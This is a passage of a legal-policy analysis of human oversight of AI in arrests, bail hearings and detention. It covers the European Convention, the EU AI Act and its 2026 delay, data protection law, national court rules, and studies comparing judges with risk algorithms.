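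The last step is proportionality in the narrow sense, which weighs what the detention achieves against the harm it does. The result depends on what the 30 people were rearrested for. Two months in a cell and perhaps a lost job would be far too harsh if most had stolen food or ridden a bus without a ticket, but the balance would be different if most had attacked a former partner. The judge cannot tell which is the case from a score that counts every rearrest alike.

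The photograph match needs the same treatment. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which the handbook cites, the Strasbourg court found a violation where police had used facial recognition to identify and arrest a man who had protested peacefully and alone on the Moscow metro. The court gave heavy weight to how minor the offence was. Police looking for an armed robber would have a much stronger case for using it.

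So the score alone could not justify detaining the man, though the score together with evidence about him might. But none of the test's steps depends on whether a human does the weighing. A judge who jailed everyone whose looks she disliked would also fail the test.

### Whether existing law already requires a human

Article 5(3) of the European Convention is the best candidate for an existing requirement that a human decide. It says that a criminal suspect must come promptly before "a judge or other officer authorised by law to exercise judicial power".

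In *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979), the Strasbourg court held that the officer reviewing a detention under Article 5(3) must be independent of the executive and the parties, personally hear the detained person, review the circumstances for and against detention by legal criteria, and order release if there are no reasons to detain. In *Aquilina v. Malta* (1999), the court added that the review must be automatic, so the detained person does not have to ask for it. This makes Article 5(3) stronger than a right of appeal or an opt-out.

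The UN Human Rights Committee reads the equivalent rule in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as requiring the detainee's physical presence, partly so that the judge can ask how the police have treated him. A judge can see a bruise and ask about it even if the police left it out of their file, which software relying on that file could not do. The judge at this hearing therefore protects both the detainee's liberty and his physical integrity.

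None of these rulings concerned AI, and the governments that drafted the European Convention in 1950 had no need to specify that a judge must be human. The natural reading of Article 5(3) is still that it requires a human. The Strasbourg court treats the Convention as a "living instrument" whose meaning can develop with present-day conditions, so somebody could argue that a future system which questioned the man and weighed his answers would be "hearing" him. This argument looks weak, because a state could hardly show that the officer was independent of it if the officer was a program that it had bought, configured and could switch off.

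It requires one only at a certain point, though. "Promptly" leaves the police some time, and in *Brogan v. the United Kingdom* (1988) the court found four days and six hours too long. If a system ordered the man's detention on Friday night and a judge heard him on Monday morning, the state might well have complied with Article 5(3), provided there was reasonable suspicion against him from the start. People who think it was wrong in itself to hold him over the weekend on a system's order need a further argument or a new law.

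Article 5(3) also covers only criminal suspects. For compulsory psychiatric care, the court held in *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979) that authorities need objective medical expertise and that the patient must have access to a court and a chance to be heard, in person or if necessary through a representative. This gives the patient a hearing, but not an automatic one within days. Nobody gets a hearing before a police officer or police robot uses force in the street, where the law mostly works afterwards, through investigation and compensation. Satterthwaite's claim that human rights law already guarantees access to a human judge is therefore convincing for detained criminal suspects, but many decisions about the body fall outside that guarantee.

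### Assessing the effect on rights before use

Courts usually act once somebody has suffered harm. A fundamental rights impact assessment is meant to prevent it, by making an organisation study how a system may affect people's rights, and decide what to do about it, before using the system. The expert group recommended such assessments in 2019. Article 27 of the AI Act makes them a legal duty for public bodies, and for some private ones, that use most kinds of high-risk AI system. A bail court that wanted to introduce the risk score would have to:

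1. describe how it will use the score, for example by giving it to the judge before every first hearing;
2. state how long and how often it will use it;
3. identify the groups whom the score is likely to affect, such as defendants, their children, and victims of people whom the judge releases;
4. set out the specific harms they may suffer, such as needless detention, or inflated scores for people from heavily policed districts;
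5. describe how humans will oversee the system;
6. plan what to do if the harms occur, including who will handle complaints.

The court would then notify the authority that supervises the market for AI products, and update the assessment if circumstances changed. Article 27 sets no limit on how much harm is acceptable. It also does not require the court to consult defendants, whereas the Framework Convention requires states to consider, "where appropriate", the views of people whose rights are at stake. A court could thus complete every step and still introduce a bad score. However, it would have a written record of what it knew, which might be very useful to a defence lawyer who could obtain it.

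#### What providers and deployers do now

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has studied how well prepared organisations are. For FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers interviewed providers (who develop and sell AI systems), deployers (who use them) and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The researchers also held a few interviews and focus groups with people whose rights such systems may affect.

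None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias. A firm taking this approach might check whether it was storing a defendant's data securely but not whether its score would keep him in jail longer.

The sample cannot show how common this is across Europe. The interviews also took place soon after the AI Act's adoption, before the duty to assess applied and before the EU's AI Office had produced a template, so they are not evidence that Article 27 has failed. They show how little practice there was to build on, and many interviewees were unsure what the Act required. Several still thought it would help them make better products and stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

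FRA worries more about systems that may escape assessment altogether. An exception in the Act, known in the field as the "filter", covers systems that are used in a high-risk area but do not materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform only "a preparatory task". Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Some interviewees disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk.

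FRA's example is software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish where they come from. If the software is wrong and no official notices, a person may lose their right to asylum, even though the task sounds preparatory. The filter could not apply to the risk score, because the Act excludes systems that profile people, but it could perhaps apply to a tool that summarised the man's file for the judge. In 2020 the Parliament's committee wanted an impartial outside body to decide which systems were high-risk, and FRA's findings lend some support to that proposal.

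A simple score might fall outside the Act in another way. Some interviewees thought the Act's definition of an AI system could be read to exclude less complex methods such as logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that weights a few facts and adds them up. A bail score may use nothing more complex than this. FRA argues for a broad definition, since simple systems can also be biased and do serious harm. That seems right, because a detained person loses the same liberty however simple the formula was, and their rights under the European Convention still apply.

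### The British proposal for an AI law

The UK has neither an AI Act nor a duty like the one in Article 27. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated law, after an inquiry that received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's report, concludes that British law on AI is patchy and that large developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Its examples include tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

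*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 formal recommendations from the committee. One is that the new law should give full effect to the Framework Convention, which the UK signed in 2024 but has not ratified. The committee also wants to ban some practices, including AI that infers emotions, "inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data", and systems powerful enough to evade effective human control.

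A UK parliamentary committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out the main proposals. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before use. Both developers and users would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks, and organisations would have to disclose when they use AI that can significantly affect people. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice, monitor harms and punish breaches. The committee also warns that human involvement is not meaningful just because a person is present.

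For the man in the case, prior approval would be a larger change than an impact assessment, because the British proposal would let someone outside the court refuse permission, whereas Article 27 has the court examine its own plans. Disclosure would also help him, since he might otherwise spend his hearing disputing a witness who doesn't exist, unaware that software picked out his photograph. It is unclear whether the law would ban the face search itself, because that depends on what counts as "inappropriate", and the committee leaves the details to a public consultation.

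### Objections to the rights-based view

#### "Human-centred" is too vague to bind anyone

The company could call its risk score human-centred because a judge reads it, it keeps some people out of jail or the screen is easy to use. The AI Act's definitions would not rule out any of these claims. Article 7 of the Framework Convention is hardly more precise, since almost any government can point to some measure that respects dignity.

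Supporters can reply that courts often make vague words precise. The European Convention guarantees "respect" for private life, and the Strasbourg court concluded from this in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) that the police may not indefinitely and indiscriminately keep the DNA and fingerprints of people without convictions. The academic article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the new treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights standards in a similar way.

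That may happen, but the Framework Convention has no court of its own, only a conference of the parties, to which states report. The reply is therefore a much stronger defence of human rights law than of the phrase "human-centred". The man would lose very little if a government deleted the phrase from every policy but kept the rights.

#### Managing risks turns rights into costs

The Framework Convention and the AI Act both treat threats to rights as risks, to be ranked by severity and probability. Engineers assess bridges and boilers this way, but the method can go badly wrong with rights. For example, a prison might want an automated system for restraining agitated prisoners. Its assessors might rate inhuman treatment as "unlikely", weigh that risk against the savings in staff costs, and recommend going ahead. But the ban on inhuman treatment is absolute, so they should never have weighed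 the savings against it.

The proportionality test weighs rights against other interests, so supporters cannot claim that rights are never weighed. They can say that the test follows stricter rules. The state has to show that no less restrictive means would work, some rights are exempt from weighing, and the person affected can ask a court to repeat the assessment. Using probability is also legitimate, because a prison has to know which harms are likely in order to prevent them.

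A favourable assessment is no defence in court either, because the Framework Convention leaves existing rights untouched. The objection therefore succeeds against assessments that combine everything into one overall rating, but it is much weaker against those that assess each right separately and treat a probable breach of an absolute right as a reason to stop.

#### Rights for individuals miss harm to groups

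Suppose people in two districts commit equally many crimes, but police patrol one district twice as heavily and so make twice as many arrests there. A risk score trained on arrest records will rate residents of the heavily patrolled district as more dangerous. At each hearing, the judge sees a defendant whose record does contain those arrests, and her decision may look reasonable. The unfairness is visible only when someone compares hundreds of cases, which no single defendant can do.

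The rights-based texts do take this problem into account. The European Parliament's committee wanted laws against collective as well as individual harm, and supported lawsuits by consumer organisations on behalf of many people. The Framework Convention commits states to measures to overcome inequalities, and an assessment under Article 27 must identify the groups that a system is likely to affect. But defendants are not consumers, and a court that assesses its own score may not look hard for a pattern that would embarrass it. An outside regulator who could obtain all the scores and compare the districts would be more likely to find it, and this is a better argument for the British committee's proposal than anything in the man's own case.

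## The view that human control should rise with risk

Most lawmakers who regulate AI in policing and the courts ban a few uses, require human oversight of others they consider risky, and leave most other software alone. They have avoided both a general ban on machine decisions and complete reliance on people's existing rights. In court, they usually let AI support human decisions but not replace them. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law of this kind, though European data protection law already contained a simpler version of the approach.

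### Why one rule for every system would fail

The best argument for this approach is that any single rule for human checks would be either too weak or unworkable. Suppose a police force's cameras compare 100,000 faces a day with a list of wanted people. For nearly all of them the system finds no match, which in effect decides that officers need not stop that person. Spending two minutes confirming every result would take more than 3,300 hours a day. But if the system flags 20 possible matches, checking only those for ten minutes each takes less than three and a half hours. A single rule light enough to apply to all 100,000 faces would give far too little protection to the 20 people whom officers might arrest.

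Court software also varies in risk. In draft guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission treats a tool that drafts a judge's reasons as high-risk, but not one that transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload. A judge who had to approve every transcribed sentence would have less time to listen to defendants.

The European Commission's policy page *AI Act* adds that most AI systems pose little or no risk, and that older laws are insufficient when nobody can find out why a system reached its result. The second point is more convincing for hiring than for detention, where courts already demand reasons. Karayigit and Çelikkaya's *The Use of AI in Criminal Justice* describes the EU's aim in that field as AI that complements human judgment without replacing it.

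This approach depends on lawmakers classifying the risk of each AI use correctly in advance. If they rate a use's risk too low, people get too little protection even when everyone follows the rules.

### Uses that the AI Act bans

The Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit an offence if the prediction rests "solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, also shows an exception for police, who may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

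So police could not score everyone in a town by age, address and employment and then watch those with the highest scores. The score in the detained man's file is probably lawful. Another part of the draft guidance, the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, discusses a reoffending score that police calculate for young suspects after detaining them. The Commission classes it as high-risk rather than banned because verifiable facts already link the suspect to a crime. But in this man's case, the main fact is that a face-recognition system selected his photograph. If the match is wrong and the police have no other evidence, the score's lawfulness depends on the same error that led to his detention.

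The other ban relevant to arrests covers live face recognition by police in public places. Police may use it only to look for missing people and certain victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing it. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police may start at once and request approval within 24 hours. The ban does not apply to the man's case, because the police searched for his face later, from a recorded image.

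The bans have applied since February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement. That could mean police forces are complying or that nobody has checked.

### Uses that count as high-risk

*Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains the Act's main list of high-risk uses. For policing, it lists tools that estimate whether someone will offend or become a victim, lie detectors, tools that assess the reliability of evidence, and profiling during investigations. For migration, it lists lie detectors, assessments of the risk a person poses, and tools that help officials examine asylum and visa applications. For courts, it lists systems that help a judge interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to the facts. It also lists systems that identify strangers by comparing their faces with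 a database.

The entry on reoffending mentions law enforcement authorities, not courts, but the Commission's draft includes scores that criminal courts use. The system that recommended detaining the man would probably also fall under the entry for courts. The Act therefore permits AI to propose a judicial decision, a use the European Parliament wanted to ban in 2021, if the provider and the court meet the duties for high-risk systems.

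They cannot avoid those duties by involving a person in the decision. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise escape regulation by adding an "approve" button.

The Commission published the draft guidance in May 2026, and it will not be binding even when final. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

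### Who must oversee the system

Article 14 of the Act deals mainly with design. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets them understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias. A provider could help with automation bias by displaying a score's error rate beside the score, but design cannot ensure that a tired judge considers it.

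Article 14 does not require a human to make the decision. A court could comply with it by using a system that detained people by default, as long as a trained duty judge could reverse the order. Other laws prevent this in Europe.

The article is stricter about biometric identification, such as the search for the man's face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. The Act requires this because a wrong match has significant consequences, according to an introductory recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Under the same recital, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person who ran the search.

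How much the second person adds depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each checker would wrongly accept 20 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept 4 of the 100, but if the second checker trusts the first, both will accept the same 20. Two colleagues in the same office looking at the same photographs are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be between 4 and 20.

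National or EU lawmakers can drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. An officer alone on a night shift may have no colleague to ask. But these authorities can detain someone because of a match, so the exception removes the protection where a mistake would do the most harm.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, here the police or the courts, must follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. For face searches, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the logs must identify the people who verified each match, which could help a defence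 lawyer question them about how long they spent checking it.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The man could learn that the judge relied on his score, but Article 86 does not clearly entitle him to the formula.

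The only sentence in the Act that reserves a judge's decision for humans is in Recital 61: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties on their own.

### What data protection law adds

Data protection law is older and depends less on how a system works. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

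The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, rather than the GDPR, governs police and criminal courts when they investigate, prosecute or punish crimes, so its Article 11 is the relevant rule for the man's arrest and bail hearing. It requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention.

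Unlike the GDPR, the Directive makes no exception for consent, which seems right, because people in police custody can rarely refuse anything freely. But it would let a parliament authorise automated detention as long as a human was available on request. The European Convention on Human Rights is an obstacle to this for criminal suspects, because it requires that they be brought promptly before a judge.

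Psychiatric hospitals and immigration offices may detain people, but they usually fall under the GDPR because they are not dealing with crime. Two people detained in the same conditions can therefore have different rights against an automated decision, depending on why they are held.

Article 22 and Article 11 apply only to "solely" automated decisions. If a human takes a real part in a decision, neither article applies, but the system's high-risk status under the AI Act stays the same. Authorities therefore have a reason to claim that a human decided, so courts have a reason to check whether that is true.

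#### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice made such a check in 2023, in its ruling on SCHUFA, the German credit-rating company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and the company gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied the score.

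The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe the applicant no detailed explanation, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how the score worked. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, which is stronger than the opt-out its wording suggests.

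The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it applies to a bail hearing only by analogy. Suppose judges detain 96 of every 100 defendants who have the man's score. They may be drawing strongly on the score, or they might have reached the same results without it. A better test would compare this rate with the rate for similar defendants before the court bought the software. If judges used to detain 60 of 100, the score is probably deciding many cases, but if they used to detain 95, it may just match what they already thought. To make this comparison, a defence lawyer would need court records that one client's file would not contain.

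#### When a human must check every hit

In June 2022 the Court ruled on an EU law about airline passengers. Under it, national authorities compare booking data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court held that a human must individually review every hit before the authority passes it on for action. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had found at least five out of six hits to be wrong.

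That figure shows that the automated search was poor and that reviewers rejected a lot of its output, but it cannot be used to work out how many wrong hits they accepted or how many dangerous passengers the system never flagged.

The Court ruled that countries must give reviewers clear, objective criteria, and that authorities should give preference to the reviewer's result when it differs from the system's. A passenger who goes to court must be able to have a judge examine the criteria and how the program works. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because people might then be unable to explain why the system had flagged someone.

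The ruling binds authorities that handle passenger data, not every police force that uses facial recognition. It is still good evidence of what EU judges would expect from a police officer reviewing 20 possible matches.

### The arrest and the hearing under these rules

If the man's case happened in an EU country in December 2026, some of the rules that would protect him best would not apply yet.

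| Step | Who must do what | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Police limit it to a specific crime and record it in the file | AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Match | Two trained people confirm it separately, unless the law exempts the police | AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Arrest | An officer takes a real part in the decision, unless a law with safeguards allows automation | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Binding through national law |
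| Arrest | Police have something beyond the match | AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Risk score | The court assigns trained overseers and keeps logs | AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Hearing | A judge hears the man in person and decides | European Convention, Article 5(3) | Binding |
| Hearing | The final decision remains human | AI Act, Recital 61 | Guidance |
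| Afterwards | The court explains the role of the score if he asks | AI Act, Article 86 | Of doubtful use before December 2027 |

The police would not need a judge's permission for the search even if Article 26 already applied. The article requires authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, for searches of recorded images for a known suspect or convicted person. But it exempts searches that first identify a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence, and a search using a still from a shop's camera at the time of the theft would probably qualify. The article therefore requires a judicial check for someone the police already suspect, but not for someone unknown to the investigation.

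The two rules on arrest sound alike but have different requirements. The Directive concerns who makes the decision, so an officer who considers the match and then chooses to arrest has probably complied. Article 26 concerns the evidence. Police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the search, so an arrest based on the match alone would breach Article 26, however carefully the officer considered the match. Witnesses, a receipt or the man's own coat could provide the additional evidence needed.

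Until that rule applies, his best argument is the European Convention's requirement of reasonable suspicion. A likely match may justify asking him where he was, but a court could well find that it did not justify arresting him.

At the hearing, the judge may read both the score and the recommendation to detain. Unlike many overseers, she has the authority to reject them, but Article 26 would also require the court to ensure that she had training and support. The court would also have to complete the impact assessment before using the score. Judicial independence complicates the training, because the court may teach her how the score works but must not tell her how much weight to give it.

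If the judge orders detention, the defendant can ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. The EU has postponed part of the Act, but not this article. However, the article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so a defendant who relied on it before the high-risk rules applied could expect a dispute over whether the system that produced his score counted as high-risk.

### The delay, and the proposal to change Article 22

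The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. A month before, the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Duties for the listed uses, including policing, migration and courts, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to delays in technical standards and in national supervisory authorities, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes for the change, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers have kept up to date, reports that by October one of the standards had appeared and the rest were still in development.

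Some public authorities may have even longer, because Article 111 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives them until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless the design changes significantly. A court that bought a risk-scoring tool early could use it for years before the duties applied, while a more cautious court that waited until 2028 would have to comply at once.

The amending law also weakened a duty that was already in force. Providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support staff in learning about it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter training duty for people who oversee high-risk systems remains, but starts only in December 2027. Police could therefore act on matches in 2027 with less training than the law required in 2025.

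In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Commission and its supporters in business want certainty for firms that automate decisions about things like small loans. Digital rights groups want to keep the present right, and fear that automated decisions will come to count as necessary when they are only convenient.

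The new structure might matter less than it seems, since the Court of Justice already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. The change to what counts as "necessary" is more serious. An applicant can currently argue that a lender had staff who could have considered the application, but could no longer do so under the proposal.

The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the changes will become law only if the Council and Parliament agree on a final text. The outcome will not affect the man in the case, because the proposal would not change the Law Enforcement Directive.

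### Too much regulation, or too many gaps

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU more time. The missing standards support part of her complaint, because a small company cannot easily prove that people can "effectively" oversee its product if nobody has settled how to test that.

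The strongest example for her side might be software that only searches for prisoners whom a court should release. If it misses someone, that person stays in prison, as they would have without the software. Yet if it helps a judge apply the law to each prisoner's case, it falls into the same category as software that recommends detention and carries the same duties.

Other critics think the Act leaves too much out. They object to the exemption that providers can claim for "preparatory" tools, and to the exclusion of systems that governments use exclusively for national security or defence. The Commission's draft guidance also treats software that predicts where burglaries will happen as outside the high-risk category, because it does not assess individuals. Karayigit and Çelikkaya note that predictive policing has disproportionately targeted minority neighbourhoods. If the software sends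 extra patrols to a neighbourhood and these inflate residents' risk scores, the software still falls outside the high-risk category, even though the scoring of individuals falls within it.

The gap is even larger for physical integrity. The draft also leaves out systems that detect weapons, or a posture suggesting that someone is holding one. The Commission reasons that these systems identify objects or behaviour, not people. But if such a system mistakes a phone for a gun, the officers who get the alert may shoot the person holding it.

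Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act is also poorly suited to AI agents. Agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and the Act does not necessarily class them as high-risk. For example, a detective might ask an agent to identify a shoplifter. The agent might search several databases, discard two suspects and write a persuasive report about a third. The detective could stop the agent, an ability Article 14 requires for high-risk systems, but would have little reason to, because each step would look harmless and the discarded suspects might never appear on screen.

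*The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* makes the more basic objection that the Act does not directly address what legal basis officials need for automated decisions, or how a human should review such decisions before a case reaches a court. Defenders can answer that the Act was never meant to replace national law on police powers or court procedure. That is a fair answer where such law exists, but people in other countries have no clear right to have an official reconsider an automated decision, even if the system is well documented.

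For decisions about liberty and the body, the criticism that the Act leaves gaps seems stronger than Raposo's criticism that it overregulates. Police forces and courts are few compared with the businesses that use AI, and the Act mostly requires police and courts to provide training, keep records and make a second check, which a careful court would want to do anyway. Raposo's criticism has more force for the thousands of companies whose products rarely lead to anyone's detention.

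### National rules for courts

Some countries require human judges in their own laws. Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting orders. In Italy "magistrate" includes prosecutors, so the rule also covers the request to detain someone. Until the AI Act is fully in effect, the justice ministry must authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts. The EU's delay of the Act has therefore extended this requirement.

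In the United States, Virginia passed a narrower statute in 2025, which took effect that July. It covers only criminal cases, from pre-trial detention and prosecution through sentencing, probation and parole. The official legally responsible for each decision must make it, and no such decision may be made without a human decision-maker's involvement. The statute preserves defendants' existing rights to challenge an AI tool's recommendation or prediction, but that provision does not require a vendor to reveal its formula.

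China's rule comes from an opinion that the Supreme People's Court issued in December 2022, which is a policy document for the courts and not a statute. It says that AI may not replace a judge in making a decision, however far the technology advances. AI results may serve only as a reference, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. The opinion also lets users decline an AI tool's help or stop using it at any time, which neither the Italian nor the Virginian law states explicitly.

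The same Chinese document, however, encourages software that warns when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. A judge who is free to ignore a recommendation may still hesitate if her superiors will receive an alert. The software would flag some judgments that resulted from bribery or carelessness, but also some in which the judge had noticed something unusual about the defendant. The opinion promises that the judge decides, but that does not guarantee her freedom in practice, which depends on what happens to judges who trigger alerts.

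In all three places, a human judge would decide whether to detain the man. None of these rules would stop her from reading his risk score first or require her to explain why she followed it. Italy's ministry could keep the software out of her court, which would protect him more reliably than her formal power to reject the score.

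## The view that the more accurate decision-maker should decide

Italy, Virginia and China all leave detention decisions to human judges, however often the judges are wrong. People who evaluate a legal system mainly by its results find this hard to defend, because they care more about how many people the decisions harm than about who makes them.

Suppose a judge and an AI system would detain the same number of defendants, but the judge more often picks the wrong ones. If she decides, some people whom the system would have safely released are jailed, and others whom it would have detained go free and attack someone. The first group lose their liberty needlessly, and the victims of the second suffer the kind of injury that the right to physical integrity exists to prevent. The argument for the more accurate decision-maker therefore relies on the same rights as the requirement that a human decide.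 Its supporters can fairly ask why defendants and victims should bear these harms to keep a human involved.

The argument would support leaving decisions to judges if they made fewer serious errors than software, and its conclusion could differ between, for example, bail, sentencing and prescribing drugs. It leaves aside the separate dispute over whether an accurate machine decision could still wrong someone.

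### What accuracy can settle

Suppose 200 defendants get the same high score as the man awaiting his hearing. His file gives a rearrest rate of 30 in every 100, so police would rearrest 60 of them if courts released them all. Detaining all 200 would prevent those 60 rearrests, but it would also hold 140 people whom police would not have rearrested.

Suppose police would also rearrest 80 of the 800 people with lower scores, and a judge working without the score would detain 200 people too, but choose them less accurately. A decision is "correct" in the table if it detains someone whom police would have rearrested or releases someone whom they would not have.

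| Policy | People detained | Rearrests prevented | People held needlessly | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 860 |
| Detain by score | 200 | 60 | 140 | 780 |
| Detain by the judge's choice | 200 | 45 | 155 | 750 |

Most people would not be rearrested if released, so releasing everyone is the most accurate policy, although it prevents no offences. Few people would conclude that courts should never detain anyone. They would want to know how serious the 60 offences were and how long the 140 people spent in jail.

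Detaining people by score holds 140 people needlessly to prevent 60 rearrests, or a little over two needless detentions for each rearrest prevented. Someone who would accept three needless detentions to prevent one rearrest should favour this policy, and someone who would accept only two should oppose it. Better data could change these numbers but could not determine what ratio either person should accept.

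Accuracy does settle the comparison between the score and the judge, at least by these counts. Each leads to 200 detentions, but using the score prevents 15 more rearrests and spares 15 people a needless stay in jail, so it is better whatever ratio one accepts. The outcome-based argument is therefore much stronger on whom to detain than on how many, which is why the best studies compare judges with algorithms at the same release rate.

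### Judges and algorithms on bail

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison. It used more than half a million New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to build and test an algorithm that predicts misconduct by released defendants, mostly failure to appear in court. The algorithm is a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

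*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and risk tools. In the simulations it reports, courts that followed the algorithm could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as before, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more misconduct. Racial disparities in detention would also have shrunk.

The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%, and seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. A model that the researchers trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges did, which suggests that inconsistency accounted for part of their errors.

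Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who were given a score by an algorithmic tool. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool added up points for facts such as age at first arrest and past convictions, then recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining. Of those it recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail, either because the judge detained them outright or because they did not pay bail.

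On average, these overrides raised misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. When they overrode the algorithm, 10% of the judges did better than it and 90% did worse, with nearly 70% doing no better than if they had chosen at random.

The successful judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk people just after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

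Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show reliably which judges are good. A court that allowed only the judges who seemed good to override the algorithm would probably require some good judges to follow the algorithm.

The setting also limits what the study shows about judges in general. The judges in the study usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted under five minutes. The defendant attended by video, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The study is therefore good evidence against leaving the decision to a judge who decides quickly from a written report, but weaker evidence against leaving it to one who hears the defendant in person and questions the police about their case, as the European Convention on Human Rights requires.

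Other results are less favourable to algorithms. A study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American score, misclassified more people than judges working alone and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Rambachan reanalysed the New York data under weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's improved results where judges made such mistakes, but the effects of replacing all their decisions were more ambiguous and depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

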